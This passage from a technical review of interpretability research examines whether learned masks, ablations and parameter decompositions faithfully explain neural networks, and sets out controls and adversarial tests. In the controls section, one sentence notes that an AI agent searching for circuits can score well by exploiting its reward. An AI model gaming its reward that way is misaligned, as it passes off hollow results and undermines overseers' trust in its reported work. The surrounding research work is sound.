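Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, scaled this up to ImageNet. They learned a score for each weight and kept the highest-scoring 30% in each layer. In a network with 69 million random weights, the 20.6 million they kept classified 73.3% of the photographs correctly, the same as a smaller network with 21.8 million trained weights. Training all 69 million weights gave 78.1%. The 73.3% depended on using constants with random signs as the weights, but weights drawn from a normal distribution still reached 68.0%.

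Random transformers can also perform well when masked. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) reused the random weights of a single transformer layer for every layer, with a different mask each time. With pretrained word representations, the masked network achieved 98% of a small trained transformer's translation score on one dataset and 92% of a larger one's on another. In *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) proved that a wide enough random attention layer very probably contains a masked version that approximates any given attention layer with the same input size. The required width exceeds the input size only by a factor that grows logarithmically. They extended the proof to transformers without normalisation layers, but it does not show that gradient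 descent will find a suitable mask.

One reply is that these masks keep far more weights than a useful explanation would. Ramanujan and colleagues got their best accuracy by keeping 30% to 70% of the weights, and their worst near 0% and 100%. They attribute this to the number of possible masks, which is largest when half the weights are kept. In a network with a million weights, choosing which half to keep can encode about a million bits, compared with about 81,000 for choosing 1% of the weights and about 11,000 for choosing 0.1%. A strong sparsity penalty therefore limits how much a mask can encode that wasn't in the original network.

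How easily a mask can fit a task depends on the size of the network as well as the number of weights the mask keeps. When Ramanujan and colleagues kept the same number of weights but widened the random network, accuracy improved because the search had more weights to choose from. A search for a ten-node circuit in a very large model therefore has more freedom than the circuit's size suggests. Many interpretability tasks are so simple that a few dozen bits of freedom in choosing the mask might be enough to fit them.

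### Drori's tests on small circuits

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, looked for invented functions in exactly the kind of circuit that seems safest, the small and readable ones that Gao and colleagues found in models with very few nonzero weights. Drori trained two-layer language models on simple stories. One was dense, and in the other three between one weight in 64 and one in 500 was nonzero. Drori then learned masks over nodes for three tasks:

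- **Pronouns.** After "when leo ran to the beach," the model should predict "he", and after a female name "she".
- **Two names.** After "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", it should predict "her", which refers to the first name.
- **Question marks.** It should end a short sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

On the two tasks involving names, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss, as Gao and colleagues had reported. On the question-mark task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

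Drori then changed the pronoun task to a nonsensical one in which the target was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The correct continuation of "when rita went to the woods," was therefore another "when". No sensible language model would make these predictions, yet a mask that kept about 30 nodes brought the loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.95 for the target word.

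The ordinary pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Drori calls this difference somewhat reassuring, and it is the best reply to the experiment. A circuit's size is some evidence of whether the model already had the function, but only when compared with the size of a nonsense circuit. Without that comparison, a 30-node circuit with a low loss would look like a success.

The nonsense task also depended on the gender of the name, which the model had already learned to detect, so the mask may only have had to invent a new connection from gender to output. That makes the result less alarming. A harsher test would split the names at random, regardless of gender. However, Drori used only ten names, each with two possible answers, so even a random split would contain only ten bits of information.

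The other results concern circuits for the real tasks. An attention head first computes an attention pattern, which sets how much it reads from each earlier position, and then copies information from those positions accordingly. In one intact model, the head that mattered for pronouns attended strongly from the last word to the name. The pronoun circuit contained none of the nodes that compute this pattern, so in the circuit the head attended equally to every position. The circuit still worked because the kept nodes that supply the copied information were active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere. Someone who took the circuit as an explanation would therefore miss how the intact model finds the name.

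Masking also changed the roles of some nodes. In a circuit for the two-name task, one node was positive if the first name was female, and it lowered the score for "him". In the intact model, the same node's activation at the last word didn't depend on the first name, so it couldn't have lowered the score in response to a female name. A node in a question-mark circuit separated questions from statements only after masking. Drori's remaining example is weaker, because masking may only have shifted the node's activation by a constant. The node was negative on female names in the masked model and positive on male names in the intact one, so it apparently had a higher value for male names in both.

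The last experiment tested whether masks generalise as the model does. Drori trained masks for the two-name task only on prompts whose names had opposite genders. On those prompts, choosing the pronoun that matches the first name gives the same answer as choosing the opposite of the pronoun that matches the second. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The intact model was right 89% of the time on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender ones, so it must have relied mainly on the first name.

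Of 100 masks trained with different random starting points and data orders, 77 reached a loss below 0.15. Many of these gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, so they had learned the wrong rule. Adding same-gender prompts to the training data would probably fix this particular failure, but a mask that isolated the model's own method should have behaved like the model on those prompts without being trained on them.

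The wrong rule may exaggerate a real part of what the intact model does. If the model used only the first name, its accuracy should be about the same on both kinds of prompt. The drop from 89% to 81% is consistent with a minor contribution from the second name, which some masks could have isolated and made to look like the whole explanation.

Drori concludes that the method of finding circuits is flawed, but draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Some of Gao and colleagues' evidence still holds, notably their correct prediction of how the intact model miscounts brackets. Their necessity test is less conclusive, because a node can be necessary for its original role even if the circuit uses it for a different one.

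Drori also scored circuits by how many of the model's 20 most important nodes they contained, measuring importance by removing one node at a time. Every circuit scored poorly. But the missing nodes often had dense activations with no clear meaning, and Drori suspects that they merely keep other activations in their normal range, so the low scores may be only weak evidence against the circuits.

### Replacement values and normalisation

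Gao and colleagues replaced excluded nodes with their average activations, but Drori set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits at the same loss. The pronoun task took about 100 nodes with averages and about 10 with zeros. Drori later suspected that the larger circuits might have been more faithful. The size difference may not be general, since a commenter on the study reported usually finding the opposite.

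Smaller circuits aren't necessarily better, because the optimiser can exploit whatever the replacement does to the rest of the network. For example, it can remove components whose effects cancel. It can also exploit normalisation layers, which rescale a model's activations to a standard size. If masking shrinks the activations, the next normalisation layer amplifies what remains.

Suppose the final activation has two parts, one of size 3 that favours the correct answer and one of size 4 that does everything else. Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so dividing by the length scales the first part to 3/5 = 0.6. If a mask reduces the first part to 0.3 and the second to 0.1, the length falls to about 0.32, and the same division scales the first part to about 0.95. The model becomes more confident in the correct answer even though the mask has removed 90% of the part that favours it.

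Drori found that the activations entering the final normalisation layer were smaller in the masked models. The natural remedy is to run the intact model first, record the number each normalisation layer divides by, and use the same numbers in the masked model. In the example, dividing by 5 leaves only 0.06, so the mask would have to keep more of the useful nodes. When Drori reused the intact model's numbers, the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger.

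It is less clear whether they also became more faithful. On the two-name task, fixing the divisors improved generalisation to same-gender prompts in a wider model and worsened it in a narrower one. Drori notes that all 100 runs in each condition shared one set of tuned training settings, so a lucky or unlucky choice could have affected all of them. Fixing the divisors closes one loophole but evidently isn't a complete solution.

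In a larger study, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues measured how replacement values affect the choice between circuits. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size that automated methods had found for the same task. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the intact model's, then tested how often it gave the model's answer on new prompts. For one task, they counted valid answers instead. The table gives the share of pairs in which the circuit with the better score did worse on the test.

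| Replacement value | Pretrained language models | Models built around a known circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from another prompt | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Average activation | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zero | 41.2% | 28.9% |

The ranking of the three replacements deserves some caution because the test on new prompts always used activations from other prompts, which favours scores based on the same replacement. Many of the mistakes were also small. When scores for the pretrained models used activations from other prompts, the wrongly preferred circuit was only about one to two percentage points worse on average.

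Replacing removed activations with zero can do much more harm. For a task that asks for a later year than the one in the prompt, Geng and colleagues made circuits by swapping parts of a published one. When they used zeros, the worse circuit got the better score in 53.4% of pairs, and in those pairs it was on average 25.5 points less accurate than the other circuit. When they used activations from other prompts, the worse circuit got the better score in 4.4% of pairs.

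To test whether the replaced signals caused the mistakes, Geng and colleagues took 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored the intact model's signals on some connections outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded connections was enough. The search tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and the circuits in some pairs were within a few points of each other, so luck may explain some of the corrections, though it is unlikely to explain most of them.

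### Optimal ablation

Optimal ablation, the method of Li and Janson mentioned earlier, replaces a component with the least harmful constant. If M(X) is the intact model's output on input X, and M(X, a) is its output when the component always has the value a, that constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

where L measures how far apart the two outputs are. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average damage is an average of theirs, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member.

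Suppose a neuron outputs 2 on half of all inputs and 12 on the other half, and the next layer computes the distance between that output and 7. The distance is always 5, so the neuron provides no useful information about the input. Setting its output to zero changes the distance to 7, and setting it to its average of 7 changes the distance to 0, so both methods would make the neuron look important. Optimal ablation sets the output to 2 or 12, which keeps the distance at 5.

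Li and Janson compared replacement values for removed components in GPT-2 small, using the earlier task of naming who received an apple. They removed one attention head or one layer of neurons at a time. They used counterfactual ablation as a reference. It takes the component's value from the same sentence with different names, so it disturbs little except the information about the names.

| Replacement | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's, median | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
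|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average activation | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Activation from another prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, then, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value rather than from losing the information the component carried.

The same approach works for circuits. At 1,000 connections, the best circuits with optimal constants had 88% lower loss than the best ones with activations from other prompts, 62% lower than with averages and 32% lower than with counterfactual values. With the other replacements, automated searches found circuits that had 84% to 85% less loss than one researchers had traced by hand, with no more connections. With optimal constants, the reduction was only 29%, which suggests that poor replacement values had made the hand-traced circuit look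 much worse than it was.

The drawback is that the constants are trained too. Li and Janson start each constant at its component's average and adjust it by gradient descent. In their circuit searches, they learn the constants and the mask together. A constant can't carry information about the input, but it acts like a new bias, which can change what the remaining units respond to. Some of the reduction in loss may therefore come from the search's added freedom to build something new. Optimal ablation is safer for measuring the damage from removing a few parts than for showing that a tiny circuit does a task by itself. For a mask over weights, the closest equivalent would be a learned bias for each unit, which has the same drawback.

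### When different runs give different masks

Even a mask that creates no new mechanism may show only one of several ways a network can do a task. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, found an early sign of this. They fine-tuned BERT on nine language tasks and removed attention heads and layers of neurons, least important first, for as long as the model kept at least 90% of its performance. They repeated this with five random seeds.

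The surviving heads varied a lot between seeds, with agreement between 0.15 and 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Prasanna and colleagues explain that most heads had similarly low importance scores, so the method could have removed many of them about equally well. Random selections of heads and layers of the same size mostly performed as well as the chosen ones. But these subnetworks often contained more than half of the model, so even a random selection could be expected to perform well. Each seed also produced a differently fine-tuned BERT, so some of the variation came from differences between the networks.

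Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, removed that ambiguity by keeping GPT-2 frozen. They learned masks over the connections between components for the same apple-giving task, set excluded connections to zero, and added a penalty for reusing connections from an earlier mask. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, got every example right. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, about twice as many as two random selections of those sizes would.

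Chen and colleagues infer that several separate mechanisms for the task are active in the model at once. Their own inverted masks cast doubt on this. Removing the first circuit leaves more than 90% of the second in place, along with everything else in the model, yet accuracy fell to 46%, slightly below chance. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism at work in the ordinary model, it should have kept accuracy much higher. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the second circuit works only when a mask has silenced the rest of the network. The second possibility would be another case of a mask building its own solution. (Training also rewarded each mask for making the rest of the model fail, so the low accuracy isn't surprising in itself.)

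The circuits had a little more in common than the low overlap suggests. Twenty masks that differed only in their random starting points together selected 6,560 connections, 20 of which appeared in every mask. Chance alone would produce none. In the runs with the overlap penalty, a shared core of 11 connections was right more than 90% of the time by itself. Chen and colleagues then reduced this core to three connections, which were right 86.7% of the time.

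Those three connections form a chain from the input, through the first layer of neurons and one attention head, to the output. None of them sets the head's attention pattern, so the head probably attends to every position about equally. The wrong name appears twice in each prompt and the right name once, so a head that lowered the score of every name it attended to would usually produce the right answer. Such a circuit could pass the test without identifying who gave the apple to whom.

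Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues banned all three, their method could no longer find a good circuit for the whole task, though it could still find one for each of the task's two sentence patterns separately. These results are good evidence that no single connection is indispensable, but much weaker evidence that the model has no preferred mechanism.

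How much masks vary between seeds also depends on the training objective. In tests of another mask-learning method, Chen and colleagues compared masks trained to produce the correct answer with masks trained to match the model's full output distribution. On the apple-giving task, the least similar pair of masks had an overlap (IoU) of 0.06 with the first objective and 0.34 with the second, because fewer masks can match the full distribution. The second objective required more connections, and it lowered accuracy from 99.8% to 88.3% on a task about completing Python documentation, but it is a sensible default when the aim is to describe the model.

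*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how four models distinguish living from non-living things, repeated its search on three samples of data and found overlaps between 0.8 and 1.0 among the resulting circuits. But the search ranked connections and kept the highest, and such a method can return the same circuit every time even if the model contains others that would work. Agreement between runs therefore shows that the method is reliable, but doesn't show that the circuit is unique. Disagreement doesn't make a mask false either, as the earlier examples with backups showed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) repeats earlier researchers' advice to measure faithfulness directly instead of relying on overlap.

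### Controls to report

Six controls cover most of these problems, and a study that uses a learned mask to explain a network should report them. The table describes them for a keeping mask.

| Control | Procedure | Result that should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Random-weight network | Repeat the whole search, including the tuning, on an untrained copy of the network | A similar loss at a similar size |
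| Nonsense task | Learn a mask for arbitrary answers to the same inputs | A circuit about as small as the real one |
| Equal-size random mask | Keep the same number of parts in each layer, chosen at random | Similar performance |
| Several seeds | Relearn the mask from different starting points and samples of data | Masks that behave differently on new inputs |
| Held-out distribution | Compare the masked and intact networks on inputs unlike those used to learn the mask | Different answers, including where the intact network is wrong |
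| Inverted mask | Remove the selected parts and restore everything else | The network still does the task |

Researchers already use several of these checks. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) measures how many standard deviations separate a circuit from random ones, how much the circuit changes when the data change, and whether it carries over to a related task. *MechRL* (2026), which trains an AI agent to search for circuits, checks whether each circuit is necessary and compares it with a random one of the same size, because a circuit can score well merely by exploiting the agent's reward.

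The equal-size random mask is the easiest control to pass. In the four models of *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, the circuits were 86 to 94 percentage points more faithful than random ones. But the learned masks of Zhou and colleagues also far outperformed random masks on digits, in untrained networks. Beating a random mask shows only that the search worked. The random-weight network and the nonsense task are more informative because they test whether the same search succeeds where there is nothing to find. The nonsense task is still needed even if a method passes the random-weight control, because a mask could repurpose basic features that an untrained network lacks.

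If the network still works under the inverted mask, the mask may be wrong or the network may have a backup. The held-out test gives the most direct evidence of a wrong explanation, but only if the rules a mask might have learned give different outputs on the new inputs. More opposite-gender prompts would not have exposed the faulty masks in Drori's experiment. Choosing the right inputs requires thinking of the rival rule in advance, and for most tasks nobody has a complete list of rival rules.

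## Testing importance under many random and adversarial removals

Researchers usually check a keeping mask by removing everything outside it at once. This check misses weights whose effects cancel. Suppose that on some input, weight d raises a network's output by 1 and weight e lowers it by 1, and the damage is the squared change in the output. If each weight is either fully present or fully absent, then

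damage = r_d + r_e − 2·r_d·r_e

so removing either weight alone does damage of 1 and removing both does none. With λ = 0.2, the keeping objective comes to 0.4 if the mask keeps both weights, 1.2 if it keeps one and 0 if it keeps neither. The best keeping mask therefore discards both.

The game-theoretic scores don't help here because both weights have Banzhaf and Shapley values of zero. The slope for d is 1 − 2q_e, which is zero at q_e = 1/2 and averages zero as q_e ranges from 0 to 1. Removing one weight at a time gives each a score of 1, but that test misses backups. A trained mask's result depends on its initial keep probabilities. If both start at 0.9, gradient descent keeps both weights, and if they start at 0.5, it drops both.

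For this one input, leaving out both weights is reasonable, since together they have no effect. But combining explanations of different inputs can cause errors. Suppose that on another input e receives no signal and the network needs d. The explanation of the first input lists neither weight, and the explanation of the second lists d but not e. A network built from both lists contains d without e, so it gets the first input wrong.

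### The any-combination rule

In their 2026 work on splitting a language model's parameters into parts, Bushnaq and colleagues use a stricter rule. They count a part as unimportant on an input only if removing it, wholly or partly, in any combination with other unimportant parts leaves the output about the same. Since removing d without e changes the output, both weights count as important.

The any-combination rule also excludes explanations that amount to a lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine one component for each training example, which reproduces the network's output on that example, plus a filler component that makes them all add up to the original weights. Each example's component gives the right output when it runs alone, but none of them reflects how the network computes. They fail the rule because switching on some of the supposedly unimportant components would spoil the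 output.

Backups remain a problem because either weight in the capped-sum network can count as unimportant as long as the other counts as important. The explanation therefore still leaves out one of the two arbitrarily.

### Splitting weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods for dividing a network's weights into parts, and recent versions apply this rule. Each part can span many weights, because a function need not correspond to any single weight. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. That fact might be spread across many neurons in several layers, yet a single direction in parameter space could describe it.

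The recent methods split each weight matrix W into rank-one pieces:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Each piece measures how much of one pattern, V_c, is in its input, and adds that amount times a second pattern, U_c, to the output. For example, if V_c is (3, −1) and U_c is (1, 2), the piece is a matrix with rows (3, −1) and (6, −2). For an input of (1, 1), the measured amount is 3 − 1 = 2, so the piece adds (2, 4) to the output. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which matters because networks seem to compute more functions in a layer than it has neurons.

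A second network, the importance function, gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for each input. In a language model, g can differ at every token. One training step with random masks goes as follows.

1. Run the original network on a batch of text and record its activations and output.
2. Pass the activations to the importance function to get g for every piece at every token.
3. For each piece and token, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and set the mask to m = g + (1 − g)·u, which lies between g and 1.
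4. Rebuild each matrix as the sum of its pieces multiplied by their masks, run the network again and measure how far its output is from the original.
5. Add a penalty on the size of the importances, and another on any gap between the sum of the pieces and the original matrix.
6. Update the pieces and the importance function together, leaving the original network alone.

A piece with g = 1 is always fully present, while a piece with g = 0 can be anywhere from absent to fully present. The table compares this with the usual learned mask, which has one keep probability p per weight.

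| | Learned weight mask | Parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A single weight | A rank-one piece, also learned |
| Score | One p for the whole dataset | A separate g for each input |
| Random draw | 1 with probability p, otherwise 0 | Any value between g and 1 |
| Effect of a zero score | The weight is always absent | The piece is present by a random amount |
| Penalty | Sum of p | Sum of g raised to a power |
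| Usual target | The right answer on one task | The original network's output |

Parameter decomposition differs most from ordinary masking in how it treats pieces with a score of zero. As an ordinary mask's keep probabilities approach 0 and 1, its draws become identical, and by the end of training, only one combination is being tested. Parameter decomposition keeps including the zero-scored pieces at random strengths throughout training, at half strength on average. Its mask also changes smoothly with g, so training doesn't need the gradient estimators used for on-off switches.

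The explanation consists of the pieces and their importances, and it has to hold for the whole range of masks. Fractional masks can mislead when they are part of the explanation, but here they are only used to test it.

Letting importance vary by input makes short explanations possible. A fixed mask for all text would have to keep every piece that any sentence needs, which could be nearly the whole network. But varying importance by input also means the importance function could do some of the computing itself, by selecting exactly the pieces that produce the right answer. The random removal strengths partly guard against this, because the function can't guarantee that a piece will be absent.

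### From attributions to random masks

Braun and colleagues introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. Each component had a value for every parameter in the network, rather than being a rank-one piece. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each component affected the output, kept the k components with the largest effects, and trained them to reproduce the original output without the others. Additional loss terms made the components add up to the original network and favoured simple components. The method recovered known mechanisms with small errors in toy networks, including one that had to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

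The method needed as much memory for each component as for the whole network, and users had to guess k in advance. The gradients could also give inaccurate estimates of importance, as they do for the other gradient scores. The training test removed all the lower-ranked components together, so it checked only one combination.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced the rank-one pieces, the importance function and the random masks in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025). They tested the method on toy networks with known answers. One network compresses five inputs into two hidden units and then reconstructs them. The method could use up to 20 pieces for the first matrix, but it found the right five and shrank the others to almost nothing. The five pieces pointed in the correct directions and averaged 99% of their true size, compared with about 90% for the older method.

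A harder version added an identity matrix, which passes its input through unchanged, between the two hidden units. The correct way to split that matrix is into two pieces that are nearly always in use, however many different inputs pass through. The stochastic method found these pieces, but the attribution-based method did not.

The two methods also disagreed about the network that computes 100 functions. The older one divided the output matrix into about 100 components, one per function, while the newer one found 50 pieces that act together as a single unit. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think the older result came from a bad choice of k. The newer method could produce a similar split when the penalty on importance was too high. They later traced this problem largely to masks that could go below zero. A bad setting is much harder to spot in larger models, where nobody knows the right answer.

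Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended the stochastic method to transformers. The original importance function processed each position separately, which is a limitation for text. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more for predicting what follows, even if both have the same representation. Christensen and Smith added a small attention layer to the importance function so that it could use the context.

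They then decomposed GPT-2 small using just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays golf". Of the 96 pieces, two were active only on Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Suppressing either name's pieces in the original model made that athlete's sport much less likely and had little effect on the other sentence. The edited model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for golf's most famous athlete, so the edit affected recall only from name to sport.

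A model that has to reproduce only two sentences doesn't need most of its weights, and training could use the spare ones to build a new, smaller circuit. To guard against this, Christensen and Smith replaced only random subsets of the layers at a time, so that the replacements had to work with intact layers. That makes an invented circuit less likely but can't rule one out. In their toy transformer, the decomposition matched the output almost exactly, but the attention pattern in the first layer differed noticeably from the original. Some of that difference may come from positions that don't affect the answer.

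### Adding an adversary

Random masks test average damage, and harmful combinations can be too rare to raise the average much. In the earlier example with d and e, suppose there is a penalty of 0.05 times each importance. With random masks, the best importance for both is 0.7, which still allows a mask that causes damage of 0.09. If the loss uses the worst permitted mask instead, the best importance is 0.95 and the worst damage is 0.0025.

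The gap between random and adversarial removal grows with the number of parts. Suppose 10,000 unimportant parts each change an output by 0.001, half raising it and half lowering it. Giving the parts random strengths typically shifts the output by about 0.03, while removing all the parts that lower it raises it by 5.

In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added an adversary and called the resulting method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. The adversary replaces the random numbers u with numbers adjusted by gradient ascent to increase the damage. Each piece's importance limits how far the adversary can weaken it, and a piece with an importance of 1 can't be weakened at all. Half of the reconstruction loss comes from random masks and half from the adversary's masks.

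The adversary makes three updates per training step and carries its numbers over to the next batch. This saves computation and keeps the adversary from tailoring the numbers to a single text. The adversary also controls the leftover difference between the pieces and the original matrix. This difference always has an importance of zero, so the decomposition can't leave a needed computation there.

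Two unrelated circuits can sometimes share one rank-one piece, and the ordinary penalty doesn't favor separating them. Another new term does, by assigning a higher penalty to one piece that is important half the time than to two pieces that are each important a quarter of the time.

### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them in the 24 matrices they decomposed. They provided 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, a token position needed 205 pieces, or eight to nine per matrix.

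The next table shows how well the pieces reproduce the model. The last column gives the fraction of the original training compute the model had used when its loss matched that of the pieces.

| Version of the model | Loss | Training computation matched |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |
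| Importances used directly as masks | 2.99 | 9% |

The rise from 2.71 to 2.84 makes the model only about as good as it was roughly a quarter of the way through training. Later training may have added many weak or rare mechanisms, and the decomposition could be missing a lot of them.

The adversarial results were less reassuring. Bushnaq and colleagues tested the finished decomposition against a new adversary that used the same masks for all 128 text sequences in a batch. They measured the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the masked model's.

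| Adversarial steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Guessing evenly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8 from the original's predictions, so the damaged model is confidently wrong after 160 steps. The adversary changed only pieces that the decomposition had labelled at least partly unimportant, so the decomposition fails the strict any-combination rule.

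The decomposition held up better than some transcoders when conditions changed. Transcoders are wider networks that learn to imitate a model's layers using few active units. In Bushnaq and colleagues' comparison, transcoders trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested on those activations, but by about 3 when each layer instead received input containing the errors of the replaced layers before it. The decomposition raised the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 in both settings. The best transcoders did better than the decomposition in the setting they were trained for, as one would expect if they had partly learned to compensate for that setting.

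### Six pieces or 150

The clearest case for using an adversary comes from a single sentence, "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues froze the pieces and searched twice for the smallest set that would predict "her". The first search tested only the selected set, while the second also applied random and adversarial masks to the remaining pieces.

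| | Simple search | Search with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces selected | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her", selected pieces only | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random masks on the rest | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial masks on the rest | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Four of the six pieces carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The six also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". Removing one of them from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". This would be a successful explanation by the standards of most circuit studies.

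But the six pieces predict "her" more confidently than the whole model does. Bushnaq and colleagues infer that these pieces leave out everything that supports or suppresses rival predictions. A search with random masks and no adversary selected 14 pieces, which failed the adversarial test just as badly. The researchers suspect that most circuits found with learned masks have the same weakness. Their suspicion fits Drori's finding that small circuits can work differently from the model they came from.

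The 150-piece version isn't a full account either. It gives "her" a probability of 1.000 instead of 0.586, because both searches rewarded predicting "her" rather than matching the model's uncertainty. Its 0.443 comes from an attack of only four steps, and a longer attack would probably lower it. For the matching sentence about a prince, the adversarial search selected 160 pieces, 95 of which were at the same positions in the princess circuit. Nobody has fully explained either circuit, and it is hard to follow how 150 pieces interact to predict one word.

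### How much robustness to demand

Requiring complete robustness to an adversary would probably be too strict. In a network that packs many circuits into few neurons, the idle circuits add a little noise to every calculation. This noise normally averages out, but an adversary can remove every idle circuit that pushes the result in one direction and keep the rest, as in the example with 10,000 pieces. The requirement would then label almost everything important on every input, and the explanation would be as long as the network.

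The final evaluation uses the same masks for a whole batch because Bushnaq and colleagues want the adversary to find systematic flaws. A mask that does damage across 128 different texts is more likely to reveal a missing mechanism than one that exploits noise in a single text.

They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, and suggest starting from the removals someone might actually want to make. For example, someone might remove the pieces that are important only in texts about biology and expect the model to behave normally on everything else. A mask chosen for that purpose is very unlikely to line up with the noise on unrelated text. If a decomposition survives the removals people are likely to try, a rare combination that breaks it may not matter much.

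This is sensible for editing a model, but it weakens the claims researchers can make about the explanation. The original argument for the any-combination rule was that explanations of single inputs would combine into an explanation of the whole model, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness that requires. The attack also has no natural stopping point. The divergence rises steeply between 80 and 160 steps, so reporting only the result at 20 steps could make a fragile decomposition look fairly sound. Plotting the divergence over many attack lengths is more informative than reporting any single number.

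### Cost and limits

The method uses many parameters for the size of the model. The pieces contain about 121 million numbers, over four times as many as the matrices they describe. The attribution-based method would need about 280 billion numbers for 10,000 components. The method's importance function has roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the whole language model.

Training the decomposition took 400,000 steps and about 13 billion tokens, compared with 52 billion tokens for the original language model. If computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, training the importance function alone took about twice as much computation as training the language model. The masked runs and the adversary's updates add to that total. The penalty on importance, the learning rate and the adversary's learning rate all need careful tuning.

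Bushnaq and colleagues list several other limitations. They would like the decomposition to be much more robust and describe their adversary as fairly primitive. Their importance function sorts pieces mostly into important and unimportant, although the real effects are continuous. The test may also be too strict in requiring rank-one pieces to be separately removable even when they belong to one larger mechanism. Their diagrams of how pieces influence each other can't be used to compute the model's output, so they don't fully describe the algorithm.

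Different random seeds also give different pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each piece with the most similar one from another run, on a scale where 1 means identical up to size. The average was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained pieces. The input and output patterns matched better when compared separately, at about 0.5. The researchers doubt that a network has only one correct decomposition, and they may be right. But it would be premature to call any piece *the* mechanism for something until someone shows that the different sets support the same conclusions.

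It is not yet known whether the method works on larger models, and the first outside test was discouraging. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one matrix in each of three language models. They showed another language model four passages on which one piece was active and a fifth on which a different piece was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

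| Model | Adversarial decomposition | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

Cao and colleagues' method trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output, which is a more direct training signal than the whole model's output. It also ties each piece to a pattern in the activations. When they removed pieces to change one chosen feature of the activations, the adversarial method's pieces were no more precise than randomly chosen ones, while their own were about three to seven times as precise.

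The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method and covers only three matrices. Each decomposition used only 2 billion tokens, while Bushnaq and colleagues used 13 billion for a much smaller model. Because the results are so sensitive to the method's settings, better tuning might improve them. But when Cao and colleagues counted only the more important activations, which should have helped, the scores on the two larger models stayed close to chance.

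Their method doesn't replace the adversarial test, though. During training, it switches off all the inactive pieces together, so it tests only one combination for each input and could miss pieces that cancel each other out. Its pieces are much easier to read, but its training doesn't ensure that other combinations of them are safe to remove.
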